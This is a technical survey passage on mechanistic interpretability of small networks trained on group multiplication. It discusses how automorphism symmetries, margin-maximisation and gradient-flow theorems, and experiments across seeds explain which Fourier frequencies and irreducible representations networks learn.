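| Z₇ | one: the frequencies 1, 2 and 3 |
| Z₁₁₃ | one: all 56 frequencies |
| Z₁₁₈ | three: the 29 odd frequencies other than 59; the 29 even ones; 59 |
| A₅ | three: both three-dimensional irreps; the four-dimensional one; the five-dimensional one |
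| S₅ | six, with one irrep each |
| S₆ | seven: three pairs and four single irreps |

Modulo 118, an odd frequency other than 59 is faithful and solves the task alone. An even frequency assigns the same matrix to x and x + 59, so it determines only the answer's remainder modulo 59. Frequency 59 determines only whether the answer is odd or even. An even frequency and frequency 59 solve the task together, because x and x + 59 differ in parity. The symmetry leaves open how often networks use each of these three classes.

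A₅ is also the group of rotations of an icosahedron. In one of its three-dimensional irreps a given five-cycle is a rotation by 72 degrees, and in the other it is a rotation by 144 degrees. Conjugation by the swap (1 2), which is not in A₅, is an automorphism of A₅ that exchanges the two kinds of five-cycles and therefore the two irreps. Chughtai and colleagues mention that the six-dimensional irrep of S₅ splits into these two irreps when restricted to A₅, the even permutations. It does not split in S₅ because the odd permutations exchange the two halves.

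Every automorphism of S₅ is conjugation by some element h of the group, x ↦ hxh⁻¹. This turns ρ(x) into ρ(h)ρ(x)ρ(h)⁻¹, which is the same irrep in different coordinates. Since no automorphism turns one irrep into a different one, a network could learn the standard irrep on every seed without violating the equation.

S₆ is the only symmetric group with automorphisms that are not conjugations. It has twelve subgroups that are copies of S₅. Six of them each fix one object, and in the other six no object is fixed by every permutation. The second six exist because S₅ permutes the six conjugates of its subgroup F₂₀ without fixing any of them. Each permutation of the six objects also permutes these subgroups by conjugation. Mapping each permutation of the objects to the resulting permutation of the subgroups is an automorphism, and it turns a single swap into three simultaneous swaps.

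The standard character is 3 at a single swap, which leaves four objects in place, and −1 at a triple swap, which leaves none. The relabelling exchanges these two values and gives the character of another five-dimensional irrep, labelled by the partition (2,2,2) of 6. The derivation therefore predicts that networks trained on S₆ use this irrep exactly as often as the standard one. It looks more exotic only because people define S₆ through its action on six objects. The multiplication table doesn't identify which of the two families of subgroups corresponds to those objects.

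### A stronger result for idealised training

He and colleagues proved a stronger result than the automorphisms give. Their theorem covers abelian groups in which no nontrivial irrep is its own complex conjugate. Under their idealised training, with starting weights spread uniformly over a sphere, each neuron is equally likely to end with any of the nontrivial irreps. Modulo 15, the automorphisms divide the frequencies into three classes: 1, 2, 4 and 7; 3 and 6; and 5 alone. By the theorem, all seven frequencies are equally likely, even across classes.

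The additional equality comes from the idealised training, which changes each neuron's weights to increase a sum with one term for each frequency. These terms all have the same form, so exchanging those for frequencies 1 and 5 leaves the sum unchanged, even though no relabelling of the numbers modulo 15 exchanges the two frequencies. With ReLU instead of squares, the sum no longer splits into separate terms. AdamW also breaks the additional symmetry, because it adjusts each weight separately, while exchanging two frequencies mixes the weights of different elements. For ordinary networks, only the equalities within the three classes are certain.

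He and colleagues do not answer the corresponding question for non-abelian groups, but in their formula the terms for the two four-dimensional irreps of S₅ also have the same form, so idealised training would favour neither. Chughtai and colleagues found the standard irrep more often than the other, so this preference must come from something that the idealisation leaves out, such as ReLU.

### Shifts and phases

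Relabelling by an automorphism changes the frequency, but shifting the labels changes only the phase. Adding s to the first input and t to the second adds s + t to the sum. A network that stores the weights of x + s at x, those of y + t at y and those of z + s + t at z is therefore as accurate as the original. For the left input, the wave cos(2πkx/n + φ) becomes cos(2πkx/n + φ + 2πks/n), so its phase moves by 2πks/n. The phase of the right input moves by 2πkt/n, and that of the output by the sum of the two. The relation between input and output phases stays the same, but the phases themselves are arbitrary. If the weights of all elements have the same starting distribution, every such shift is equally likely.

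Modulo 113, these shifts move a phase in steps of 3.2 degrees. Frequency 59 modulo 118 is a special case because its wave takes only two values, equal in size and opposite in sign, and a shift by 1 swaps them. In the idealised setting, He and colleagues prove that the phases are uniform over the whole circle and independent of the frequency.

A shift moves all the neurons of a network at once, so it explains why the phases as a whole differ between runs. It does not explain why they spread out within one network, as the numerical integration requires. The symmetry would also hold if all neurons of one frequency had the same phase, provided that this phase varied between runs. In He and colleagues' setting, the phases spread out because the neurons hardly influence each other while the scores are small, so each neuron ends with its own random phase.

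For a general group there are three independent shifts, because (sxh)(h⁻¹yt) = s(xy)t for any s, h and t. In a ρ-set circuit, s and t only exchange the pairs (b, b′). A complete circuit contains all the pairs, so these two shifts leave it unchanged. In other words, it is bi-equivariant. The shift by h replaces the vector a by ρ(h)a. In the S₃ example with a 15 degrees from corner 1, the closest wrong answer differed from the right one by the swap (2 3). When a moves to its other images, the closest wrong answer differs by (1 2) or (1 3) instead, with equal probability. None of these shifts changes the 15-degree angle, so the symmetry does not make the angle arbitrary.

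### What kind of explanation this is

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse networks at three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr introduced in 1982. The computational level concerns what a system computes and why that is the appropriate thing to compute. The algorithmic level concerns the steps it uses, and the implementation level concerns how those steps are physically carried out. Marr's example was a cash register. He derived addition from requirements on a bill, such as that the order of the goods must not matter and that returning an item must cancel its price. His requirements are the axioms of an abelian group.

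The GCR algorithm, the coset circuit and the ρ-set circuit are all proposals at the algorithmic level. The claim that exchanged irreps solve the task equally well is at the computational level, because it follows from the multiplication table alone. The claim about probabilities fits none of the three levels, which describe a system at work, because it also depends on how training produced the system.

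The philosopher Marc Lange discussed explanations of the first sort in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?* (2013). A mother tries to divide 23 strawberries evenly among three children without cutting any, and fails. The fact that 3 does not divide 23 explains her failure better than an account of her movements would. She would have failed under any laws of nature, and for Lange the explanation works because this necessity is stronger than that of natural laws. The number of strawberries is a contingent fact, but it is given in the question of why she failed.

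Like the mother in Lange's example, a researcher who searches for the frequency that solves addition modulo 113 better than all the others must fail. Multiplication carries each frequency to every other, and no change of optimiser or hardware could alter that. Lange's account less clearly covers the equality of probabilities. This equality follows necessarily from the four conditions, but the conditions are facts about how people set up the training. Whether the account applies depends on whether the question already takes these facts for granted.

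The symmetry argument does not meet Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of an explanation in mechanistic interpretability. Such an explanation must concern the network itself, refer to real entities within it, be falsifiable and trace a continuous causal chain from the input to the behaviour. The argument is falsifiable, because if frequency 1 appeared clearly more often than 14 over many random starts and selections of pairs, one of the four conditions would have to be false. But it doesn't refer to any part of a network or trace a causal chain. It is closer to what they call a nomological explanation, which derives a phenomenon from general principles.

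That is hardly a defect by the standards of their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*. There they observe that circuit explanations rarely come with laws about which circuits a network is likely to contain and how these relate to each other. They count lawfulness and unification among the virtues of a good explanation, and they reject a strict opposition between laws and mechanisms. For group tasks, the automorphisms provide such a law. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that the best explanation depends on what its user wants to do with it. Automorphisms don't help someone guarantee the accuracy of one network, but they do help someone work out which findings about that network will carry over to one trained from another seed.

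### Does it explain an individual run?

This argument explains why no frequency modulo 113 has an advantage across many runs, but not why a particular run ended with frequency 14. The outcome of a single run depends on its random starting weights and training pairs.

Still, the symmetry makes the size of the lead, the size of the weights required and the form of the algorithm the same for both frequencies, so none of these can explain why the single run learned 14 instead of 15. The explanation must involve something that differs between the two frequencies, as the starting weights and the selection of training pairs do.

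The derivation also gives a prediction about individual runs. If Nanda and colleagues had started their run from the same weights and training pairs, with both relabelled through multiplication by 8, it would have ended with the frequencies 1, 3, 11, 36 and 54 and had the same loss at every step. Only rounding errors could make the results differ, since small differences can grow over thousands of steps. Two runs are enough to test this, without any knowledge of the circuit.

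### Is it causal after all?

A second objection draws on James Woodward's account in *Making Things Happen* (2003), in which a causal explanation shows how the outcome would change if someone intervened on the factors it cites. People can intervene on a network's input encoding. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) gave the frequencies unequal strength in the encoding, and the network learned the strongest ones first. The absence of a preferred frequency therefore depends on the encoding, which looks like an ordinary cause.

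The objection succeeds against the view that the argument is purely mathematical, because the argument's four conditions are causal facts. Another criticism of Lange leads to the same conclusion. Carl Craver and Mark Povich pointed out in 2017 that the mathematics in the explanations Lange describes also works in reverse. If the mother divided her strawberries evenly among three children, she did not have 23, but her success does not explain why she had the number she did. Similarly, unequal frequencies would show that one of the four conditions fails without explaining why it fails. The set-up explains the outcome because it comes first and causes it.

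But the group determines which irreps are interchangeable, and the causal conditions do not. With the same encoding, the same kind of starting weights and the same optimiser, addition modulo 113 has one class of frequencies, addition modulo 118 has three, and S₅ has no two interchangeable irreps. Nobody can intervene on the fact that doubling is an automorphism of Z₇, so one can only train on another group, which is a different task. Woodward allowed for explanations that cite a fact no intervention could change and still show what would be different if it were otherwise. His example was the derivation of the stability of planetary orbits from the number of dimensions of space.

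The symmetries also explain what stays the same when the encoding changes. Kunin and colleagues encode the number x by shifting a fixed list of numbers by x places. Shifting the inputs still maps this code to itself, but multiplying them generally does not. The encoding should therefore determine the order of the frequencies and leave the phases free. Their analysis is consistent with this, since it fixes only how a neuron's input and output phases relate to each other and to the phase of the code.

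## What has been proved about training

The symmetries of the multiplication table alone do not explain why each neuron ends up with a single frequency. Since 2023, researchers have proved several theorems about this, each for a simplified network or a simplified form of training.

### The solution with the largest margin

The first result concerned the best possible end point of training, not the path to it. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) studied the margin, which is the right answer's smallest lead over any wrong answer across all input pairs. Larger weights give larger leads, so they compared only networks whose weights have the same total size. An earlier theorem justifies this choice by showing that if training minimises the usual loss plus a penalty on weight size, the best solution approaches the largest possible margin as the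 penalty shrinks to zero.

Their theorem for addition modulo a prime p has four assumptions:

- The hidden layer squares its inputs instead of applying ReLU, and it has no added constants.
- The training data is the whole table.
- The total size of the weights is their L₂,₃ norm, which adds up the cubes of the neurons' lengths, where a neuron's length is that of the vector of all its weights.
- The network has at least 4(p − 1) hidden neurons, which is 448 for p = 113.

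Under these assumptions, in every network with the largest margin, each neuron has a single frequency, and every frequency has at least one neuron. For groups whose irreps are all real, such as S₅, each neuron corresponds to a single irrep instead.

The proof starts from the average lead over all pairs, which cannot be smaller than the lead on the worst pair. Morwani and colleagues measure the lead against a weighted average of the wrong answers, so that each neuron contributes separately to the average lead. They can then work out which neuron contributes most for its size, and its weights are waves of one frequency. They combine such neurons so that every pair has the same lead. The lead on the worst pair then equals the average, which is as large as possible, so no other network of the same size can have a larger margin.

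The last step depends on the unusual norm. Doubling all of a neuron's weights multiplies both its output and the cube of its length by eight. One large neuron therefore incurs the same penalty as several small ones with the same total output. Ordinary weight decay penalises the square of the length, which grows only fourfold, so it favours a few large neurons. This may be one reason the theorem's networks need all frequencies, while Nanda and colleagues' transformer used five of 56.

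Some networks that square their inputs fit the whole table with weights that are not concentrated on any frequency, but their margin is smaller. In experiments modulo 71, Morwani and colleagues also found single-frequency neurons in a ReLU network with the ordinary penalty, a case their theorem does not cover. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) point out in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* that even where the theorem applies, it describes the solution with the largest margin but not when the structure forms.

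### How one frequency wins within a neuron

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyzed how the weights change during training. They started from very small weights, so the network at first gives all answers almost the same probability. While this holds, each neuron changes almost independently of the others. The frequencies within a neuron also change almost independently of each other if the network squares its inputs and trains on the whole table.

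For one frequency in one neuron, let A be the height of the wave in the input weights, which both inputs share, and let φ be its phase. Let B and ψ be the height and phase of the wave in the output weights. The important quantity is the misalignment D = 2φ − ψ, which is zero when the output phase is double the input phase. Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with ever smaller steps, the rates of change modulo n are approximately

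A′ = 2n·A·B·cos D

B′ = n·A²·cos D

D′ = −n·(4B + A²/B)·sin D.

(The paper has a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its equations for the two phases give a plus.) Under the third equation, the phases turn until D is zero, which explains the doubled phase that Yip and colleagues had found in trained networks. This happens quickly; if A and B start equal, sin D has fallen to a fourteenth of its initial value by the time B has doubled.

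Under the first two equations, larger waves grow faster relative to their size. Suppose that two frequencies in a neuron are aligned, that A is √2 times B for each, and that the first wave starts 25% larger than the second. Then B grows at the rate 2nB². When the first wave has grown tenfold, it is 3.5 times as large as the second, and when it has grown a hundredfold, it is 26 times as large. If waves grew in proportion to their size, the first would remain 25% larger and no frequency would take over. Growth is faster than proportional because the gradient for each layer contains the weights of the other.

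He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, because a neuron's random starting weights determine which frequency will win. In their experiments, the winner combines a large initial height with a small misalignment. They proved this only for the case where all frequencies start with the same height, in which the one with the smallest misalignment wins with high probability. In their later paper on general groups, they proved the complementary case, where all phases start aligned and the largest wave wins.

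An ordinary random start has unequal heights and phases. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) allows both, but identifies the winning frequency only indirectly, as the one that would be the first to grow without limit if the simplified equations remained valid.

### How the neurons combine

A single trained neuron does not compute the right answer. With squared inputs and aligned phases, its contribution to the score of a candidate z for inputs x and y is proportional to

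cos²(w(x−y)/2) · [cos(w(x+y−z)) + 2cos(wz + 2φ) + cos(w(x+y+z) + 4φ)],

where w = 2πk/n for the neuron's frequency k. Only the first term in the brackets favours the right answer. The other two depend on the phase φ, and they cancel when one adds up many neurons whose phases are spread evenly round the circle. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote in which the individual biases cancel.

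The factor in front remains. In ReLU networks the corresponding factor is |cos(w(x−y)/2)|, and here it is squared. Multiplying it out gives

½cos(w(x+y−z)) + ¼cos(w(2x−z)) + ¼cos(w(2y−z)).

If every frequency contributes equally, the waves in each of these terms add up to a single peak, and the score becomes, up to scale and an added constant,

2·1[z = x+y] + 1[z = 2x] + 1[z = 2y].

For addition modulo 7 with x = 1 and y = 3, the correct answer, 4, gets a score of 2. The wrong answers 2 and 6 each get a score of 1, and all others get 0. Larger weights increase these differences until the correct answer has almost all of the probability.

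In the later paper, He and colleagues extend the formula to every Abelian group in which no irrep except the trivial one is its own complex conjugate:

2·1[z = xy] + 1[z = x²] + 1[z = y²].

The condition holds exactly when the group has an odd number of elements, and it guarantees that the right answer has the highest peak. In such a group, x² and y² are equal only if x = y, in which case both also equal xy and all three peaks fall on the right answer. If x and y differ, the two false peaks fall on different wrong answers, and each is half as high as the true one. In a group with an even number of elements, both false peaks can fall on the same wrong answer. Modulo 6, for instance, 1 and 4 both double to 2, so by this formula the wrong answer 2 would tie with the right answer 5.

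The false peaks come from the squares of the individual inputs, and they remain after averaging only because the proof uses the same weights for both inputs. With separate weights and independent phases, these terms also cancel in the same calculation, leaving only the peak at the correct answer.

The formula needs many neurons and all frequencies. He and colleagues tested how much each requirement matters by constructing networks for addition modulo 23 with 128 neurons of fixed strength and varying the number of frequencies.

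| frequencies used | average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| all 11 | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

When all frequencies were present but the phases came from only a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, higher than the 3.14 from giving every answer equal probability.

### Extending the result to any finite group

For a general group, a neuron's coefficient at each irrep is a matrix, so training has to select both an irrep and a structure inside that matrix. He and colleagues write θ¹ and θ² for the left and right input weights of a neuron in their squared-input network (the superscripts number the inputs), and ξ for its output weights. Each of these three functions on the group has a fixed length, and a small fixed factor keeps the scores close to zero.

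While the scores are small, lowering the loss amounts to raising the right answer's score relative to the average candidate. For one neuron, this means increasing what He and colleagues call its energy,

Ω = Σ d_ρ tr( ξ̂(ρ)* θ̂²(ρ) θ̂¹(ρ) ).

The sum runs over the nontrivial irreps ρ, the hats mark Fourier coefficients, and the star is the conjugate transpose. Written without the Fourier transform, the energy is the average of θ¹(x)·θ²(y)·ξ(xy) over the whole table, minus the product of the three functions' averages. It is large if the output weight ξ(xy) is high whenever the product of the input weights, θ¹(x)·θ²(y), is high.

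In the Fourier form, no term contains two different irreps. The irreps are connected only because the three functions have fixed lengths, so a larger share for one irrep leaves less for the others. Concentrating the length in one irrep raises the energy because each term is a product of three coefficients. Suppose two irreps have the same dimension, and all three functions give a share s of their squared length to the first and 1 − s to the second. If the coefficients are aligned, the energy is proportional to s^(3/2) + (1 − s)^(3/2), which is 0.71 for an even split and 1 for full concentration. The even split is an unstable equilibrium, so any small advantage for one irrep grows. An even split between two directions inside a coefficient matrix is unstable for the same reason.

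He and colleagues prove that with random starting weights, each neuron almost surely converges to a state with two properties:

- Only one nontrivial irrep remains, together with its complex conjugate if that is a different irrep.
- The three remaining coefficient matrices have rank one, and each is a positive multiple of a product of the other two. For example, ξ̂ is a positive multiple of θ̂²θ̂¹.

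For addition, the coefficients are single numbers, and the product relation becomes a relation between phases. The output phase is the sum of the two input phases, or double the input phase if both inputs use the same weights.

The proof has three steps:

1. Rewrite training in Fourier coefficients. Each coefficient moves towards the product of the other two, and a correction keeps the lengths fixed. This is the steepest way uphill on Ω.
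2. Classify the states where this movement stops. Some have negative energy, or zero energy with only the trivial irrep left. A neuron can reach these only if its three functions give exactly equal weight to each irrep at the start. Otherwise the differences between these weights would change in a way that is incompatible with the fixed lengths or with the limit. The states with more than one irrep, or with a higher rank, are unstable because the energy rises in some direction. The remaining states are those in the theorem.
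3. Show that a random start almost surely avoids the unstable states. The starting points that lead to them form a set of volume zero, like the points on a ridge from which a ball would roll neither left nor right. He and colleagues extended a known result for gradient descent to continuous movement on curved surfaces for this step.

The lowest-dimensional irreps can reach the highest energy, but a neuron converges to a local maximum near its starting point, which may not be the highest. On S₄, neurons converged to higher-dimensional irreps more often.

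To check the theorem, He and colleagues trained a network on a non-abelian group with 21 elements. This group has a pair of three-dimensional irreps that are complex conjugates of each other, which no symmetric group has. In the 20 strongest neurons, the coefficients were concentrated on one irrep and its conjugate, and the second singular value shrank towards zero relative to the first.

In a second stage of training, they freeze the directions of the weights and let only the overall scale grow. The loss then falls to zero if the neurons together already give the right answer the highest score. They prove that this condition holds, but only for Abelian groups with an odd number of elements. They observe perfect accuracy for the non-Abelian group with 21 elements, but there is no proof for non-Abelian groups.

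### Rank one without cosets

For a real irrep ρ, rank one means the input weights have the form l(g) = a·ρ(g)b for two vectors a and b. Wu and colleagues had found this form in ReLU networks, but in those networks b belonged to a small ρ-set, which also makes the weights constant on cosets.

The theorem does not guarantee this second property, and in its idealised setting the property almost surely fails for an irrep like the standard one of S₅. Rotating a neuron's vectors leaves the energy unchanged, whether or not the rotation belongs to the group, provided that the three weight functions rotate in matching ways. Rotation also leaves the uniform distribution of starting weights over a sphere unchanged. The final direction of b is therefore uniformly random in four dimensions. Directions fixed by a permutation other than the identity form finitely many smaller subspaces, and a random direction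 lies in one of them with probability zero.

The cosets that Stander and colleagues found in almost all neurons must then come from something the idealisation leaves out, such as ReLU or weight decay. The idealisation also cannot explain why all neurons of a ρ-set circuit share the same vector a, because its neurons develop independently of each other.

### When the encoding sets the order

In the usual encoding, all frequencies have the same strength. Kunin and colleagues analysed encodings in which the strengths differ. In their description of training from very small weights, neurons are at first dormant, meaning too small to affect the output. Each dormant neuron grows slowly while turning towards the direction that would most reduce the remaining error. When one grows large enough to affect the output, the active neurons adjust until the loss levels off. The process then repeats with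 the remaining error, so the loss falls in steps.

For modular addition with squared inputs, the best direction for a dormant neuron is provably a wave at the strongest frequency the network has not yet learned. The rate at which the neuron can reduce the error is proportional to the cube of that frequency's strength in the encoding. All else being equal, halving the strength makes the estimated wait before the network learns the frequency eight times as long.

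Their experiment used addition modulo 20 and an encoding with only three frequencies.

| frequency | strength in the encoding | loss before learning it | loss after learning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6.56 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.56 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.31 | 0 |

The losses are as the theory predicts. The network learned the frequencies in this order, and a simulation of the theory closely matched the training. Six neurons are enough to represent one frequency as well as possible, and the network had 18.

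Marchetti and colleagues extended the result to all finite groups and to products of more than two elements. They proved that two-layer networks starting from vanishingly small weights learn one irrep at a time, in an order that depends on the Fourier statistics of the encoding. To get every product of k elements right, such a network needs a number of neurons that grows exponentially with k.

However, Kunin and colleagues' proof that their step-by-step description of training agrees with gradient flow covers only a much simpler kind of linear network. For modular addition, they also assume that a whole group of neurons becomes active at once.

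According to He and colleagues, an earlier paper, *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and others, 2024), proved that invariance of a network's output under a finite group can force its weights to recover the group Fourier transform. This is a reason to expect irreps in any network with the right invariance, but the theorem doesn't cover training, so it doesn't explain why training would produce that invariance.

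### A neuron that keeps every frequency

Training does not always lead a neuron to a single frequency. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, considers a network with one ReLU neuron, trained with the usual loss and no weight decay on the whole addition table modulo a prime p of at least 5 (smaller primes have only one nonzero frequency). If the starting weights are independent Gaussians, there is a positive probability that the neuron is active at the start but never settles on one frequency.

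In the simplest case, only the pair (0, 0) gives the neuron a positive input, and the output weight for the right answer, 0, is lower than the others. The neuron's activity then makes the right answer less likely, so training reduces the two input weights for 0. After a finite time their sum reaches zero, so ReLU outputs zero for every pair and the weights stop changing. Each of the three lists of weights now has one value at 0 and another everywhere else. Such a spike contains every frequency at equal strength, so each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies has a share of 2/(p − 1), which is 1.8% for p = 113.

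A neuron can also fail in this way while staying active. In a second construction, which Memana developed in conversation with the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, the neuron memorises a single entry of the table, and its weights grow forever and again approach a spike. Similar counterexamples exist for gradient descent with a fixed step size on the full table, and for smooth versions of ReLU that are exactly zero for negative inputs. The question remains open for activation functions that are positive everywhere, such as softplus. The constructions do not cover Adam or training on small batches.

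These results do not contradict the earlier theorems. Squaring has no region where it outputs zero, and the theorem for general groups keeps the length of the weights fixed. Morwani and colleagues require at least 4(p − 1) neurons, and a single neuron cannot solve the task.

The starting points in the main construction are also extremely rare for a large modulus. All pairs except one must have a negative input, and these include p − 1 pairs with independent inputs, each negative with probability one half. There are p² choices for the exception, so for p = 113 the probability is below 10⁻²⁹. The counterexample rules out a general theorem that ReLU neurons almost surely align with one frequency, but it doesn't show that such failures are common in wide networks.

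### Squares, small scores and complete data

Most of the theorems about neurons and irreps assume squared inputs, but the networks that researchers had reverse-engineered use ReLU. He et al. give some evidence that this difference matters little for addition. They trained a ReLU network with 512 neurons to add modulo 23, then replaced ReLU with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with x², x⁴ or the absolute value, but fell to about 4%, the level of guessing, with x or x³. The network evidently relies on the part of ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike, as squaring does.

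They also show that with ReLU, a neuron that starts with one frequency develops small waves at multiples of that frequency. The force that creates the wave at r times the main frequency falls off as 1/r². In practice, squaring can even work worse than ReLU, because a few neurons with well-aligned phases grow so fast that they dominate the output unless one normalises the training steps.

The assumption of small scores is more restrictive. The theorem for general groups describes the limit after infinite time, but for an approximate loss that is accurate only while the scores are close to zero. He and colleagues prove that training on the true loss stays close to training on the approximate loss for any fixed length of time if the scale is small enough. Their bound on the difference grows exponentially with time, so it does not apply to the limit. Tian's *A Framework on Dynamics of Feature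 Emergence and Delayed Generalization* (2025) divides training into three stages, which He and colleagues list as lazy learning, independent feature learning and interactive feature learning. The theorems about neurons that do not influence each other correspond to the second stage and do not cover the third.

The assumption of complete data excludes grokking, because it leaves no test pairs. He and colleagues describe, but do not prove, what happens when the network is trained on 75% of the pairs modulo 23. The network first memorises its training pairs. At this point, each neuron's weights have one strong frequency but still contain many others. The network also gets a test pair (x, y) right if (y, x) was in the training set, because both inputs use the same weights, but it fails on all other test pairs. Weight decay then removes the extra frequencies while the main one keeps growing, and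 the test loss falls.

Wang and colleagues partly connect the case of complete data to that of incomplete data. They start from statistics of the training pairs, such as how often the answer z occurs together with y for a given x. For the full addition table, these statistics form matrices that shift a list of numbers by x places. All the shifts commute, and they share as eigenvectors the complex waves e^(2πikx/n), which each shift only multiplies by a number. The frequencies therefore follow from the data rather than from an assumption.

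If a random part of the table is missing and a fraction α of the training labels is wrong, the driving force on the weights is on average 1 − α times the force from the full table. For pure squaring, the force from a single selection of pairs typically deviates from this average by a relative amount of order 1/√n. If the activation function also has a linear part, as ReLU-like functions do, the bound on the deviation shrinks in proportion to the weights, while the force shrinks with their square, so for very small weights the bound allows a deviation larger than the force. The estimate applies only to a single moment early in training.

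In their equations, weight decay also removes any frequency in a neuron that would not grow fast enough to outpace the decay. In experiments with 10% wrong labels, a network trained without weight decay memorised all the labels and got no test pairs right. With a decay of 10⁻⁴, the network learned the wrong labels and also generalised. With 5 × 10⁻⁴, it generalised and did not fit the wrong labels, and with 10⁻³ it learned nothing.

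Kumar and Sankaranarayanan have proved results for ReLU networks trained on only part of the table. They track the Fourier fraction, the share of the variance in the hidden activations that depends only on x + y. One theorem covers primes from 101 upwards, very wide networks and a specially structured training set of nearly half the table. Under these conditions, there is a stretch of training during which the network gets all training pairs right and its loss hardly changes, but the Fourier fraction rises by about 0.1 and the test accuracy goes from zero to 100%. A second theorem covers random training sets for large primes.

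Both theorems require starting weights that Kumar and Sankaranarayanan constructed for the purpose and, unlike ordinary gradient descent, training steps of a fixed length. They have not proved that a random start leads to such weights. In 20 experiments with random starts modulo 31, the test accuracy rose from zero to more than 90% while the training loss varied by less than 8%, and the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. Even the network with the largest margin reaches a fraction of only 2/5, because squaring also produces waves in x − y, 2x and 2y. The fraction counts every function of x + y, however many frequencies it contains, so its rise does not show that each neuron comes to use a single frequency.

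## Which irreps are learned across seeds and groups

A trained neuron usually ends up with a single irrep, but which one depends on its random starting weights, so analysing one network does not establish what another seed would have learned. Chughtai and colleagues define strong universality as the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all networks trained in similar ways. Weak universality claims only that the networks share underlying principles, while the features and circuits that implement them are somewhat arbitrary. For group multiplication, the features are irreps and the circuits are the ways the weights use them.

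### Seven groups and two architectures

They trained networks on addition modulo 113 and 118, on S₅, S₆ and A₅, and on the dihedral groups D₅₉ and D₆₁. The dihedral group Dₙ consists of the n rotations and n reflections of a regular n-sided polygon. For odd n, its nontrivial irreps are a sign irrep, which is 1 for rotations and −1 for reflections, and two-dimensional irreps, each with a frequency k, as in modular addition. For each group, they trained four seeds of their 128-neuron network without attention and four seeds of a transformer with 512 neurons. They counted an irrep as key if the correlation between its character and the scores was above 0.005.

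The table gives the total number of key irreps in each set of four runs. The middle column leaves out every frequency that is double an earlier one in the same run.

| group | no attention, as listed | no attention, without doubles | transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| addition mod 113 | 49 | 30 | 14 |
| addition mod 118 | 47 | 28 | 16 |
| D₅₉ | 42 | 27 | 15 |
| D₆₁ | 49 | 28 | 20 |
| S₅ | 11 | – | 8 |
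| S₆ | 16 | – | 7 |
| A₅ | 13 | – | 8 |

The doubles matter because 0.005 is a low threshold. In one run modulo 118, the network first learned the frequencies 31, 49, 1, 12, 22 and 45. The other six on its list, 2, 20, 24, 28, 44 and 56, are the doubles of these (twice 31 is 62, which is equivalent to 56). Yip and colleagues found that ReLU neurons for addition contain a weaker second wave at twice their main frequency, so most of these later entries are probably by-products, not separate circuits. Leaving out all doubles may also remove a few frequencies that have their own circuits.

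The transformers used fewer irreps in every group, with or without the doubles, although they have more parameters. Chughtai and colleagues did not expect this and do not explain it.

### The evidence against strong universality

Across 50 more seeds on S₅, networks without attention learned the sign and standard irreps most often. They learned the other four-dimensional irrep and the two five-dimensional ones less often, at about equal rates, and never learned the six-dimensional one. Most networks had two key irreps, typically sign and standard, but some had more.

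The order in which networks learned irreps also varied. The sign irrep consistently came first on S₅, even in networks that never generalised. In the S₅ network that Chughtai and colleagues analysed in detail, it appeared around epoch 250 and the standard irrep around epoch 50,000. Otherwise, an irrep's dimension was a poor predictor of when it was learned. Of the four A₅ networks without attention, two learned the four-dimensional irrep first, one a three-dimensional irrep and one the five-dimensional irrep. In another S₅ run, the network grokked in two phases. The test loss fell, levelled off while a five-dimensional irrep developed, and then fell again.

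The researchers concluded that weak universality holds and strong universality does not. Some of their groups are better tests of this than others. Modulo 113, the symmetries of the task guarantee that any network with only a few frequencies has equally likely alternatives, so different seeds were bound to differ. A fairer test is whether the networks agree up to a relabelling of the numbers. The four transformers used these frequencies:

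- 16, 30 and 56
- 43, 49, 52 and 53
- 19, 25, 33 and 56
- 11, 12 and 18

A relabelling cannot turn three frequencies into four, and no multiplication modulo 113 turns the first set into the last, or the second into the third. Strong universality therefore fails here even if sets that differ only by a relabelling are counted as the same. On S₅, no relabelling exchanges any two irreps, so the variation between seeds there cannot come from the symmetry.

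Weak universality has held up better for features than for circuits. Wu and colleagues found single-irrep neurons in all the networks they examined. Chughtai and colleagues proposed the GCR algorithm as the shared circuit, but even the ρ-set circuit, which improved on it, fits only about half of the S₅ networks.

### Are interchangeable irreps equally common?

If the symmetry argument holds, networks should learn interchangeable irreps equally often over many random initializations and choices of training pairs, but the published runs allow only rough checks of this.

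For addition modulo 113, all 56 frequencies should be equally likely. The eight runs contain 44 frequencies after the doubles are left out, far too few to test any single one. Grouping them gives a better test. There are 20 between 1 and 28 and 24 between 29 and 56, so there is no sign that networks prefer low frequencies.

Modulo 118, the symmetry does not determine how often networks learn the odd frequencies other than 59 compared with the even ones. The networks without attention used 29 even frequencies and 15 odd ones as listed, but the even count includes doubles of other frequencies, which are always even modulo 118. Without the doubles, the count is 10 even and 15 odd, and the transformers have 6 and 8. Frequency 59, which the symmetry puts in a separate class, appeared in five of the eight runs, while the other frequencies appeared in 0.7 runs on average. It is the sign irrep of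 this group, so the preference for sign irreps is not limited to S₅.

By symmetry, the two three-dimensional irreps of A₅ should be equally common. One appeared in seven of the eight runs and the other in six, but this is weak evidence because only one run used one without the other. Their characters, rather than the symmetry, may explain why they usually occur together. The character of one irrep is 3 at the identity and 1.62 at half of the five-cycles, so the right answer leads the closest wrong answers by 1.38. Doubling this irrep's weight would raise the lead to 2.76. Adding the other irrep instead raises it to 5, because its character at those five-cycles is −0.62.

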